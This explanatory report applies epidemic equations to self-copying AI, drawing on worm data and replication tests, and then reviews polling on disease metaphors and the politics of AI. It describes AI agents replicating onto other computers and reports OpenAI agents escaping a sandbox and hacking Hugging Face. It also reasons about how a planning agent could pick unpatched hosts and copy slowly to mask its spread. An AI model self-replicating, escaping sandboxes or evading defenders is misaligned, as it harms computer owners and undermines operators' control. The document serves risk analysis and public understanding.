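A company can shut down an AI model that runs only on its own servers, but it would have far less control over one that had copied itself onto other people's computers. People who fear such copying often compare it to contagion. Researchers have already tested epidemiologists' equations for contagion on software that spreads by itself.

### The equations of an outbreak

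The basic model of an outbreak sorts people into three groups. S is the number who are susceptible, I is the number who are infectious, and Z is the number who have recovered or died and can no longer catch or spread the disease. (Textbooks usually call the third group R, which is easy to confuse with the reproduction number.) The groups change over time as follows:

- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
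- dZ/dt = γI

The left side of each equation is how fast a group grows or shrinks. β measures how easily the disease passes from an infectious person to a susceptible one. γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die, so people stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

In the second equation, infections rise only while βS is greater than γ. At the start, nearly all of a population of N people are susceptible, so one infectious person infects about βN others a day for 1/γ days. Multiplying that rate by that length of time gives the reproduction number, R0 = βN/γ, which health officials can lower by reducing either the rate or the time.

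Immunity slows an outbreak because fewer of each infectious person's contacts can catch the disease. If a share s of the population is still susceptible, each case leads to R0 × s new cases, and the outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1. The immune share must therefore be greater than 1 − 1/R0, which is two-thirds for a disease with an R0 of 3. This formula assumes that people mix at random and that immunity is complete.

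### Code Red and Slammer

Computer scientists adopted the vocabulary of disease decades ago. *Computer Virus Propagation Models* traces the concept of a computer virus to early work by Cohen. Specialists distinguish viruses, which need a person to act before they can spread, from worms, which spread through a network on their own. An AI system that copied itself without help would be closer to a worm.

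Two computer worms from the early 2000s are good tests of the equations because researchers recorded their spread in detail. Both found vulnerable computers by trying internet addresses at random, much as the model assumes that people meet at random.

| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
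| Microsoft's patch came out | 23 days earlier | About six months earlier |
| What ended the spread | A stopping time in the worm's own code | Few vulnerable computers were left |

Code Red was a worm that infected Microsoft web servers. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) found that the simplest epidemic equation fitted the first hours of the outbreak but not the last, when the worm's activity fell. Their revised model also accounted for owners patching healthy servers as well as cleaning infected ones, and for the worm causing so much traffic that it slowed its own spread. This model matched the decline well and implied that the worm had reached only about 60% of the vulnerable servers by the evening of 19 July, whereas earlier researchers thought it had reached nearly all of them.

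Zou and colleagues chose their model's settings to match the data, so the close fit shows only that such equations can describe a worm after the fact. Those settings imply an R0 of 16, so owners would have had to patch about 94% of the vulnerable servers beforehand to prevent the outbreak.

The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, explains that restarting a server removed the worm, but the server could catch it again, and some did while their owners were installing the patch. Code Red resumed on schedule on 1 August. It infected about 275,000 computers that day, 23% fewer than in July, probably because of patching. That was far short of the 94% needed to stop it.

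*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software, infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. The standard model of contagion fitted its spread extremely well until the worm saturated the networks that carried it. Slammer didn't damage files, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures. Many sites blocked the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to limit infections.

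Defenders had little time to contain the Code Red and Slammer worms. Early in an outbreak, an infected computer infects about 0.69 others in each doubling time, so it must go offline within about 1.44 doubling times to infect fewer than one other on average. That limit was 53 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms like Slammer had to be automatic.

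### R for an AI system

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that copies itself:

**R = new copies set up per week × number of weeks a copy survives**

Suppose that each copy sets up half a new copy a week, or one every two weeks.

| Average survival | R | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5 | The copies die out |
| Two weeks | 1 | Neither growth nor decline, on average |
| Three weeks | 1.5 | The copies multiply, unless they die out by chance |

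With R at 0.5, one original leads on average to only one further copy in total. With R at 1.5, the number of copies doubles about every four weeks. That is much slower than either worm, and defenders would have time to discuss a response and write a patch. They wouldn't need to find every copy at once, because the copies would eventually die out if defenders cut average survival from three weeks to less than two.

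Chance matters a lot while there are few copies. If every copy has the same constant risk of shutdown and acts independently, a single copy with an R of 1.5 has a two-thirds chance that its line will eventually die out. With ten such copies, the chance that every line dies out is less than 2%. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses a model that includes this kind of chance to design an automatic system for stopping computer worms early, when a little containment has the most effect.

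However, R only measures how many copies are made, not how much harm each one can do. One copy with access to a bank's systems could do more harm than a thousand copies on hobbyists' machines. A low R is therefore good evidence that the AI won't spread out of control, but weak evidence that it is safe.

### Hosts, immunity and variation

The "host" of a self-copying AI is computing power. A computer worm needs very little of it. The 2003 worm Slammer was 376 bytes long, and the fastest infected computer that researchers observed sent it out 26,000 times a second. A model with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 54 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes, which is more than 140 million times the size of Slammer. Sending one copy would take 72 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which was typical of a good server in 2003. The receiving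 computer would also need enough memory and processing power to run the model.

An AI system could either pay for this hardware or steal it. Suppose a suitable rented machine costs $2 an hour, or $336 a week. A copy would have to earn $336 a week to keep running, and another $168 a week to cover the first week's rent for one new copy every two weeks. A virus has no such expense. Stolen hardware costs nothing, but the owner may notice that an expensive machine is busy or that the electricity bill has gone up, so the copy might not keep it for long. In the formula, rent mainly limits the rate of copying, and theft mainly limits survival.

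Immunity also has two forms. A patch protects a computer against copies that rely on the flaw it fixes, and a cloud company that checks customers' identities can keep an AI system from renting a machine. Like a vaccine, each protects only against specific threats. An attacker can still get into a patched computer by guessing a weak password, and an identity check does not stop an attacker who breaks in instead of renting.

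Biological viruses make copying errors, some of which help them evade immunity. Exact copies of an AI model don't vary in this way, so a defence that works against one copy should work against many. Sameness also limited the first version of the Code Red worm, which spread slowly because a programming mistake made every infected server try the same list of addresses. A new version that gave each server a different list caused the July outbreak.

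But copies of a model with identical weights can still behave differently, because they respond to their surroundings. If one method fails, a capable agent may try another without waiting for a chance mutation, so its behaviour can be more varied than that of any computer worm.

### What the replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI models on the separate skills that self-replication would require: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

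These are scores on simplified tasks. The models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. It also found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

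A model can score well on each component task and still be unlikely to complete every stage of replication. If each of four stages succeeded 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would succeed only 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute therefore treats the tests as better at ruling replication out than at proving it possible, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate.

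In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, reported a test of the whole sequence. Its agents broke into other computers on a test network, then installed and started a model on them. A successful copy could then do the same to another computer. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) described this as the first known demonstration of its kind. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

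Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the 81% success rate when copying the weights of Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, rather than its own weights. In disease terms, Opus was more like a mosquito carrying malaria than a virus reproducing. The copies would be Qwen models, which succeeded in only 6% to 33% of attempts when they did the work themselves.

R depends on how many times a copy tries to spread as well as how often it succeeds. A copy that succeeds a third of the time and makes one attempt before the computer's owner shuts it down has an R of 0.33. If it makes four attempts on different computers, its R is 1.33. The number of attempts depends on how long the copy survives, and Palisade's tests on deliberately vulnerable computers give little idea of how long it would last once real owners were looking for it. Palisade has also published a simulator of worst-case spread,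 but its forecasts can be no better than its assumptions about survival. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of hacking than about AI getting out of control on its own.

Anthropic published newer experiments on 12 October 2026, this time with small models and poorly protected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate on their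 own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

Anthropic chose these devices because they are common and badly secured, so a model would have many potential hosts. Most are also weak computers. Even if engineers compressed a 30-billion-parameter model to half a byte per parameter, it would need 15 gigabytes of memory, more than a cheap TV box has. The model would have to be much smaller, or many devices would have to share the work. Small models can therefore run on more devices, but they are worse at breaking into them. Anthropic expected such systems to spread slowly.

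The company also warned that a population of copies would be hard to shut down because, as Business Today's *Anthropic warns of AI may soon hijack smart devices to replicate themselves* explains, there would be no central point to switch off. Code Red had no central off switch either, and this similarity is the best reason to compare self-copying AI with contagion. But as Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes, the experiments don't show that autonomous replication is happening in the real world.

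### When messages spread instead of models

Harmful behaviour could also spread among AI agents without any of them copying itself. An agent reads a message, acts on it and passes it on to other agents, which do the same. The agents are the hosts, and the message is the virus. The need for expensive hardware slows self-copying but not this kind of spread, because the message may be only a few sentences long and the agents are already running.

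R for a message is the number of agents that read it multiplied by the share that act on it and pass it on. If 20 agents read each post and 10% of them pass it on, R is 2 and the message spreads. If only 4% pass it on, R is 0.8 and the message dies out. A developer could lower R by limiting which agents can read one another's messages, or by training them to ignore instructions from agents with no authority over them.

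The Hugging Face attack may have spread this way among OpenAI's agents on the message board, or the agents who rushed to join it may have had a common reason to attack. Similarly, when 50 guests at a wedding fall ill on the same night, they may have infected one another, or they may all have eaten the same chicken. Many of OpenAI's agents had the same sort of impossible task and the same training, so some of them might have attacked without any encouragement. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give similar agents the same tasks, let only some of them read the board, and compare how many in each group misbehave.

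If the agents were influencing one another, a developer could stop the behaviour by separating them. Separation would not work if the cause was a shared task or shared training, because hundreds of agents would still misbehave on their own.

Traits can also pass from one model to the next through training. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, and a bad habit in that text may turn up in the new model. This is more like inheritance than infection, because the habit spreads at the pace of new releases and along a path that the developer controls and can record. OpenAI's prototype seems to have combined the two routes, since its training overlapped with the agents' use of the first message board.

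### "Infection", "mind virus" and "inoculation"

"Infection" fairly describes a computer that runs someone else's program without its owner's knowledge, but it fits a rented server poorly, because the cloud company agreed to the arrangement and makes money from it. If an AI system pays for its server, the people best placed to remove it are those who handle payments and identity checks, who may not think of themselves as working in security.

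The word also fits badly when the host is another agent, because an agent that reads a message can weigh it against its instructions, whereas people don't choose to catch the flu. Describing the OpenAI agent as a victim of infection would leave out its poor judgement in joining the attack despite its own doubts, and that judgement is what a developer most needs to fix.

"Mind virus" is an older term for an idea that spreads because people keep repeating it, whether or not it is true or good for them. The term is useful for describing AI agents because it separates how well a message spreads from how sensible it is. But it can also make any popular idea look like a disease. Agents spread a correct solution to a problem in the same way they spread a method of cheating, and the same equations describe both. Deciding whether a spreading idea is harmful requires judging its content, which people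 who call an idea a virus have usually already done.

Psychologists use "inoculation" to mean showing people a weakened form of a misleading argument so that they can resist the full version later. Some AI researchers use the word for a different technique, in which they add an instruction asking for bad behaviour to training examples that contain it. The model then tends to learn that it should behave this way when asked, and is less likely to behave badly in general.

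A vaccine prepares the body to recognise a later attack, while this technique changes what a model learns from its training. It has no equivalent of immune memory, which can fade or need a booster. Training one company's model this way does nothing for another company's model, so the technique also lacks the herd immunity that its name could suggest, in which enough vaccinated people protect the rest. Patching is closer to herd immunity, because when most computers are patched, a worm that searches at random finds fewer hosts, which makes the unpatched computers safer too.

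### A virus does not choose its targets

The main objection to the contagion comparison is that a virus does not plan how it spreads. The computer worm Code Red tried addresses at random, and nearly every attempt failed. An AI agent might instead start by looking for computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it.

Herd immunity protects unvaccinated people because a virus can't seek them out. Similarly, with an R0 of 1.5, patching a third of all computers should be enough to stop a worm that picks its targets at random. An AI agent that can tell which computers are patched would undermine this threshold by going to the others. Unless finding them takes it much longer, it can set up almost as many copies as before, and R hardly falls.

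A planning agent might also respond to its defenders. In the equations for an ordinary epidemic, β and γ are fixed, and even Zou and colleagues let only the people and the network change during the outbreak. Slammer spread so aggressively that it slowed its own growth. An agent that understood this could copy itself more slowly, so a low early estimate of R might reflect caution rather than an inability to spread faster. The equations would still track the number of copies correctly, since it can grow only if R is above 1, but past values of R would be a poor guide to future ones.

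The comparison with contagion exaggerates how easily a large model could spread. "Contagion" suggests that almost any contact is enough, but the most capable models need costly, specialised hardware, most of it in data centres whose owners keep track of how it is used. An agent that can't get hardware to run on has a reproduction number (R) of zero, however good its plan is.

Which error matters more depends on the model. A small model that anyone can download has many possible hosts, but so far it has had difficulty reaching them without help. For now it resembles a crude computer worm, and patching ordinary devices would do a good deal to stop it. A frontier model would be much better at choosing targets, but few machines could run it, so guarding its weights and checking who rents large amounts of computing power would do more good than patching ordinary devices. The contagion comparison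 will become more accurate if small models get better at breaking into computers, or if the hardware that large models need becomes cheap enough for many homes and offices to own.

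## Whether the comparisons help people understand AI risk

A researcher can use contagion as a model while keeping its limits in mind. But most people hear a disease comparison once, in a headline or a speech, and what they learn from it depends on what they already know about disease.

Someone who understands a risk can say what could go wrong, how it would happen, roughly how likely it is and what would reduce it. This is different from being alarmed or supporting a policy. A person can be terrified of AI without being able to describe how it could hurt anyone. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's study at Oxford with 1,200 American participants, found that fear and a credible message made people see more risk. Their support for regulation seemed to depend even more on hearing that regulation could work. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative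 and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that focus groups supported six proposed AI rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### No direct test found

Three searches of the main AI preprint archive and three of the wider web found no controlled experiment that showed members of the public a comparison of AI to pandemics, lab leaks, gain-of-function research or viruses. The searches did not cover PubMed, news archives or anything published after September 2026, so such an experiment may exist.

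Polls on the 2023 statement can't show what difference the comparison to "pandemics and nuclear war" makes, because everyone who answers them reads those words. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement, far fewer than in a national poll of voters, but both groups saw the same comparison. To measure the comparison's effect, a pollster would have to show half the sample a version that stopped at "global priority".

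Other studies tested arguments about AI risk but not, as far as is known, disease comparisons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including Bill Joy's warning about other technologies, but experts are a poor guide to what the public would learn. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls in which people read one of eleven arguments and estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after. In the first poll, far more people lowered their estimate than raised it. The polls also asked people whether they understood the argument, but their answers don't establish that they did.

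### A true story instead of a comparison

Engagious tested a message close to a lab leak comparison, except that it described an AI escape literally. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The July 2026 script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their "sandbox" and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

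This evidence is only suggestive. Engagious does not give the number of participants. It had no control group and changed other parts of the script at the same time. It also measured persuasion rather than understanding, so the participants may have been unable to explain how the agents got out.

The story reminded participants of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted them, but Engagious lists no diseases among its examples. "Lab leak" might be a better comparison than *Terminator*, because a film about killer robots doesn't help people see who should have maintained the sandbox. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from the public over 12 months. Counting the diseases among them would show how often people think of the comparison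 unprompted.

Comparisons to COVID-19 may help people understand AI risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction fail partly because people have no experience to relate them to. They contrast AI with nuclear war, which audiences in 1983 could picture because many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Nearly every adult remembers COVID-19, so by the same reasoning, comparing AI to it should make AI risk easier to imagine. But Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that people respond to AI warnings this way.

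They did test which messages motivate people. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans different sets of four messages from a pool of 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act. Jobs and children scored highest of six themes, and existential risk scored lowest. The ranking is useful to campaigners, but a message that ranks last can still be clear to readers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* similarly suggests using analogies that are easy to imagine, but to increase concern rather than understanding.

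### Metaphors that researchers have tested

The best controlled evidence on metaphors for AI is about bias, not catastrophe. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments, completed in March 2023, with 7,867 American adults. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or read nothing, then rated their agreement with statements such as "Algorithms can't be biased". Separate questions measured support for policies, so the researchers could distinguish a change in understanding from a change in policy support.

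| Message | Belief measured | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI "amplifies" bias | AI is unbiased | −4% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions, no metaphor) | AI doesn't need humans | −4% and −6% |

The effects are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them. FrameWorks compared each message with no message, not with the same explanation in plain words, and its plain descriptions of human involvement changed beliefs about as much as the metaphors did. The last experiment tested 14 messages, so one or two could have appeared significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

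*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an older national experiment that described AI as either a "Pandora's box", an image of something getting out, or "social progress". People who read the "Pandora's box" description supported AI less. This result is about support for AI, not understanding of its risks, and without a neutral version it's unclear which of the two phrases changed people's minds.

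A test of understanding also needs correct answers, and people who disagree about AI risk won't agree on what they are. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling people that AI is not conscious, partly because this reassured participants who had thought AI might "take over". FrameWorks counts that as correcting a misconception, but someone worried about loss of control would say it creates one, since an AI system could act against its operators' wishes without being conscious. A fair test would use questions whose answers both sides accept, such as whether a company can recall a model after publishing its weights.

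### Crime as a virus

The usual evidence that a disease metaphor changes people's thinking is a 2011 study by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. They gave students a report on crime in an imaginary city, with the same statistics in every copy, but some copies described crime as a beast and others as a virus. According to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, 56% of the virus group proposed more enforcement, a smaller majority than in the beast group, and 44% proposed social reform. When asked which part of the text had influenced them most, the vast majority of students circled the numbers and only 3% noted the metaphor. The same pattern appeared when the report used the metaphor only once.

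People have also acted on this comparison outside the laboratory. *Crime and Metaphor* (2011) mentions an epidemiologist in Chicago who ran a crime-prevention programme modelled on those for AIDS and tuberculosis, which focus on stopping spread from person to person.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) argued in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* that the original design left room for other explanations. They ran four follow-up experiments, and in two of them they also asked for people's preferences before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, however the text described it.

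Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied with two new experiments and three surveys of current opinion. They found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their earlier work, but that the metaphors still influenced people. They concluded that research on metaphor needs carefully controlled wording and up-to-date measures of opinion.

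The effect, if it is real, is fragile. The FrameWorks experiments ended the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and people who have since read about escaped AI agents may respond differently. The crime experiments measured which remedy people chose but didn't test whether the virus group understood crime any better. Their most useful lesson for AI may be that only 3% of people noticed the metaphor's influence. If people don't notice a metaphor influencing them, asking them whether a comparison helped will reveal little.

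### Do people know what gain-of-function research is?

A comparison can't explain much to people who don't know the thing AI is being compared to. In a May 2026 poll of 1,060 likely American voters, 15% said they were very familiar with "gain of function" virus research, 23% somewhat, 26% not very and 29% not at all, while 8% were not sure (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2026). The share of Americans who could define the term is probably below the 38% who claimed some familiarity, because people tend to overrate their knowledge and likely voters follow the news more than most.

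The next question included a definition and asked whether Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, had told the truth about government funding for the research. 79% gave an opinion. So at least 41% of the sample had a view on Fauci without claiming to be even somewhat familiar with the research. For these people, the phrase may bring to mind an argument about COVID-19 and little about experiments.

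"Lab leak" needs less explanation. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* cites a YouGov poll in which 66% thought it was definitely or probably true that the virus came from a Chinese lab. These people already know what the phrase means, whether or not they are right about COVID-19.

### What people would probably learn

Someone who knew nothing about AI and took each comparison at face value would probably reach the conclusions below. No experiment has tested this, so these are judgements based on how the comparisons work.

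| Comparison | What could go wrong | How it would happen | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Enormous harm in many countries within weeks | It arises in nature and spreads | Early warning, stockpiles and vaccines |
| Lab leak | Something dangerous gets out of the place that studies it | An institution neglects its barriers | Better barriers and inspections |
| Gain-of-function research | Scientists create something more dangerous than before | They take the risk on purpose | A ban or outside review |
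| Virus | Copies spread from one machine to the next | Each copy makes more, without a plan | Patches and immunity |

The pandemic comparison best conveys scale and speed, but people think of most pandemics as natural events. They might wrongly conclude that nobody can prevent a dangerous AI model and that governments can only prepare for one. They might also assume that AI catastrophes, like pandemics, come a few times a century. *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* reports that the public expects AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, so some people who hear "AI" and "pandemic" together may miss the warning and think of a cure.

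The term "lab leak" usefully draws attention to the institution, since FrameWorks found that people tend to blame harm from AI on individual bad actors, not on the companies that built it. But a leak sounds like a single event that ends once the hole is sealed, which was not true of OpenAI's agents. The comparison also leaves out models that companies publish deliberately.

Of the comparisons, "gain-of-function" best conveys that developers know they are taking a risk. It works as shorthand among biologists and policy specialists, but a speaker addressing a general audience has to explain the virus research first, and could use that time to explain how companies train AI models instead.

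Calling AI a "virus" makes it easy to understand that it could copy itself, but many people will think of a computer virus and assume antivirus software can deal with it. A speaker could add that, unlike a virus, an AI agent may choose its targets and look for a way around defences. There also seem to be no tests of whether people remember this correction as long as they remember the comparison.

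### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test all four comparisons in one survey by randomly dividing participants into seven groups. One group would read nothing, and one would read a plain explanation of how people could lose control of an AI system. Four would each read that explanation with a different comparison added. The plain version would include extra neutral text to match the others in length. The seventh group would read alarming articles about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included such a group to check that a single reading could change people's views at all.

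Afterwards, participants would explain in their own words what could go wrong, how it could happen, and what would reduce the risk. Graders would mark the answers without knowing which text each person had read. There is no agreed answer to how likely the risk is, so the researchers could ask people to rate likelihood and severity separately, as *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) did for 18 scenarios. They could then see whether any comparison changed one rating but not the other. Separate questions would measure alarm and support for policies.

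The survey would also need to test for the mistakes each comparison is likely to cause. For example, participants might read that a company published a model's weights and later shut down its own servers, and then say whether the model could still do harm. Someone who pictures a leak that has been sealed might wrongly answer no. The researchers should repeat all the questions a month later, because participants may remember a vivid comparison after forgetting the explanation that came with it.

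The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the shares p₁ and p₂ who answer correctly, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50% of the plain-explanation group answered correctly and 55% of a comparison group did, detecting the difference would take about 1,560 people per group, or 11,000 in all. That is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI headlines had 10,800 participants, according to Neuroscience News. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take only about 385 people per group.

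A comparison would be worth using if its readers explained the danger better than readers of the plain version and did no worse on the questions designed to catch errors. If readers of the plain version did just as well, the comparison could be left out.

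## COVID-era distrust of experts in the politics of AI

Comparing AI catastrophe to COVID-19 also reminds people of the experts and officials who managed the pandemic. In the United States, Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about those experts but much less about AI, so advocates who use the comparison risk making AI more partisan. But while some people apply their distrust from the pandemic to those who warn about AI, others apply it to those who build the technology.

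### Scientists, the lab leak and AI by party

In April 2020, 85% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists would act in the public interest. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* reports that this figure fell 22 points by December 2021 and has changed little since. In October 2025 it was 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats.

Before the pandemic, Republicans and Democrats were never more than seven points apart on whether science has had a mostly positive effect on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on the impact of science on society* (2026) reports a gap of at least 20 points in every survey since 2021.

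The parties also disagree more than they used to about where the virus came from. In a 2021 Politico–Harvard poll, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats said it had emerged from a Wuhan laboratory. The pollster had expected a bigger split, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*. In early 2023, YouGov found that 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought it was definitely or probably true that the virus came from a Chinese lab. Mahoning Matters reported that a later poll, apparently from May 2025, found 81% and 40%. The 2021 poll seems to have asked a different question, so the two later polls are easier to compare. Between those two, opinion changed mainly among Democrats.

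The two parties' views of AI are closer together. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on the newest national poll, which ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted among 2,545 adults on 9–13 October 2026. Majorities of both parties thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found almost the same in February and March. The survey's question, printed in the center's *AI Topline* (2026), offered the answers "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount".

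Three other polls asked different questions. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) covers a May survey of registered voters, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a September survey of adults. *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) gives results for likely voters in Georgia. The table includes the two COVID-19 questions from *5 Years Later* (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, 2025) for comparison.

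| Date and view | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–March 2026: government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| May 2026: protecting the public should come before promoting innovation in AI | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| September 2026: AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| October 2026, Georgia: government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |
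| October 2026: federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| October 2026: high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| October 2024: there should have been fewer local COVID-19 restrictions | 15% | 62% | 47 |
| October 2024: public health officials responded well to COVID-19 | 79% | 35% | 44 |

Concern about AI is still much less partisan than COVID-19 policy. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump, Democrats and Republicans were closest on AI regulation, but even there they were 65 points apart.

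Some of this agreement may be shallow. People who looked back on COVID-19 restrictions were judging rules they had lived under, whereas "regulate AI" doesn't specify any rule or its downsides. When Fox News asked a more specific question, whether to coordinate with other countries, six in ten Democrats were in favour, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone.

COVID-19 policy also began with agreement. Tyson and colleagues recall that most people in both parties accepted the first restrictions on gatherings and businesses. Republicans' positive ratings of public health officials then fell 58 points in about two years. Opinion on AI could divide just as quickly if a government starts enforcing rules that cost people money or inconvenience them.

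### Safety advocates as the new health officials

Roger Bate applies COVID-era distrust of experts to people who want AI restrained. He wrote *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank that opponents of COVID-19 lockdowns founded in 2021. Bate says he once expected fears of AI to fade, as fears of railways and bicycles had. He says the pandemic left his view of technology mostly intact but destroyed his confidence in institutions.

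He thinks that during COVID, authorities with incomplete data chose the most drastic measures, defended them with worst-case models and treated dissent as a moral failing. He blames incentives that exist well beyond public health. When the stakes look existential, officials gain by seeming decisive and lose face by admitting mistakes. People who warn about AI also describe the stakes as existential, so he expects officials to behave the same way.

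He then argues that only governments and international bodies have the power to slow or stop AI, and that they have just shown they can't be trusted with such power. Fear of AI could leave the world with permanent central control over computing and research, which might be harder to undo than the technology.

Bate asks people to examine proposals for AI oversight as sceptically as they examine claims that AI is unstoppable, though he doesn't claim that AI is safe. His request is reasonable, and his point about incentives is in one way stronger for AI than for COVID-19. In 2020 the danger was visible in hospitals, and officials could eventually compare their forecasts with the number of deaths. If a regulator stops an AI model from being built, nobody can check whether it would have been dangerous.

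His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. The essay doesn't name any COVID-19 measure, country or date, so readers can't tell which decisions he thinks were wrong. He writes that authorities rarely give up extraordinary powers, yet American states eventually reopened their schools and restaurants. He also trusts private companies more than governments because liability, competition and reputation give them feedback. But OpenAI kept testing its agents despite weeks of warning signs, and Anthropic cited its competitors when it weakened its promise to pause.

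How much his fear applies depends on whom a rule would cover. A law that makes a dozen companies report accidents gives the state little power over anyone else. His warning applies more to a law that tries to control models whose weights are already public, because it would have to cover ordinary people's computers. Legislators could address much of his objection by giving emergency powers an expiry date and publishing the costs and benefits they expect.

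In the Annenberg survey, only 7% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the government had done too much to regulate AI. But Bate is worried about future powers, so someone could share his fear and still answer "too little".

### Developers as the new virologists

Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, also begins his argument with COVID, but he wants more government oversight. He wrote his August 2026 Washington Examiner column a week after a congressional hearing where, by his account, Anthony Fauci refused to talk.

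Borelli thinks that experts enhanced viruses largely to see what would happen, that the government paid for it without adequate safeguards, and that everyone else suffered the consequences. He thinks AI developers have just as little idea of where the technology they are pushing forward will lead. Since their models have already broken into other companies' systems, he wants the government to act before a disaster this time.

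He calls a ban on funding, as in the virus policy, an "extreme approach" that would be wrong for AI. He would first make reporting of AI incidents mandatory. He would also extend Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally. Eventually, he thinks, the country may need a way to "pace" AI, which he compares to setting speed limits and installing brakes. He wants Trump to seek an agreement with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union, because American restraint would be futile if China raced ahead.

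Borelli's remedy does not fully fit the anger behind it. Many people are angry at Fauci because his institute spent public money on risky research, but AI companies mostly spend private money. Consent is the better link between the two cases, since in both a small group takes risks that could harm people who never agreed to them.

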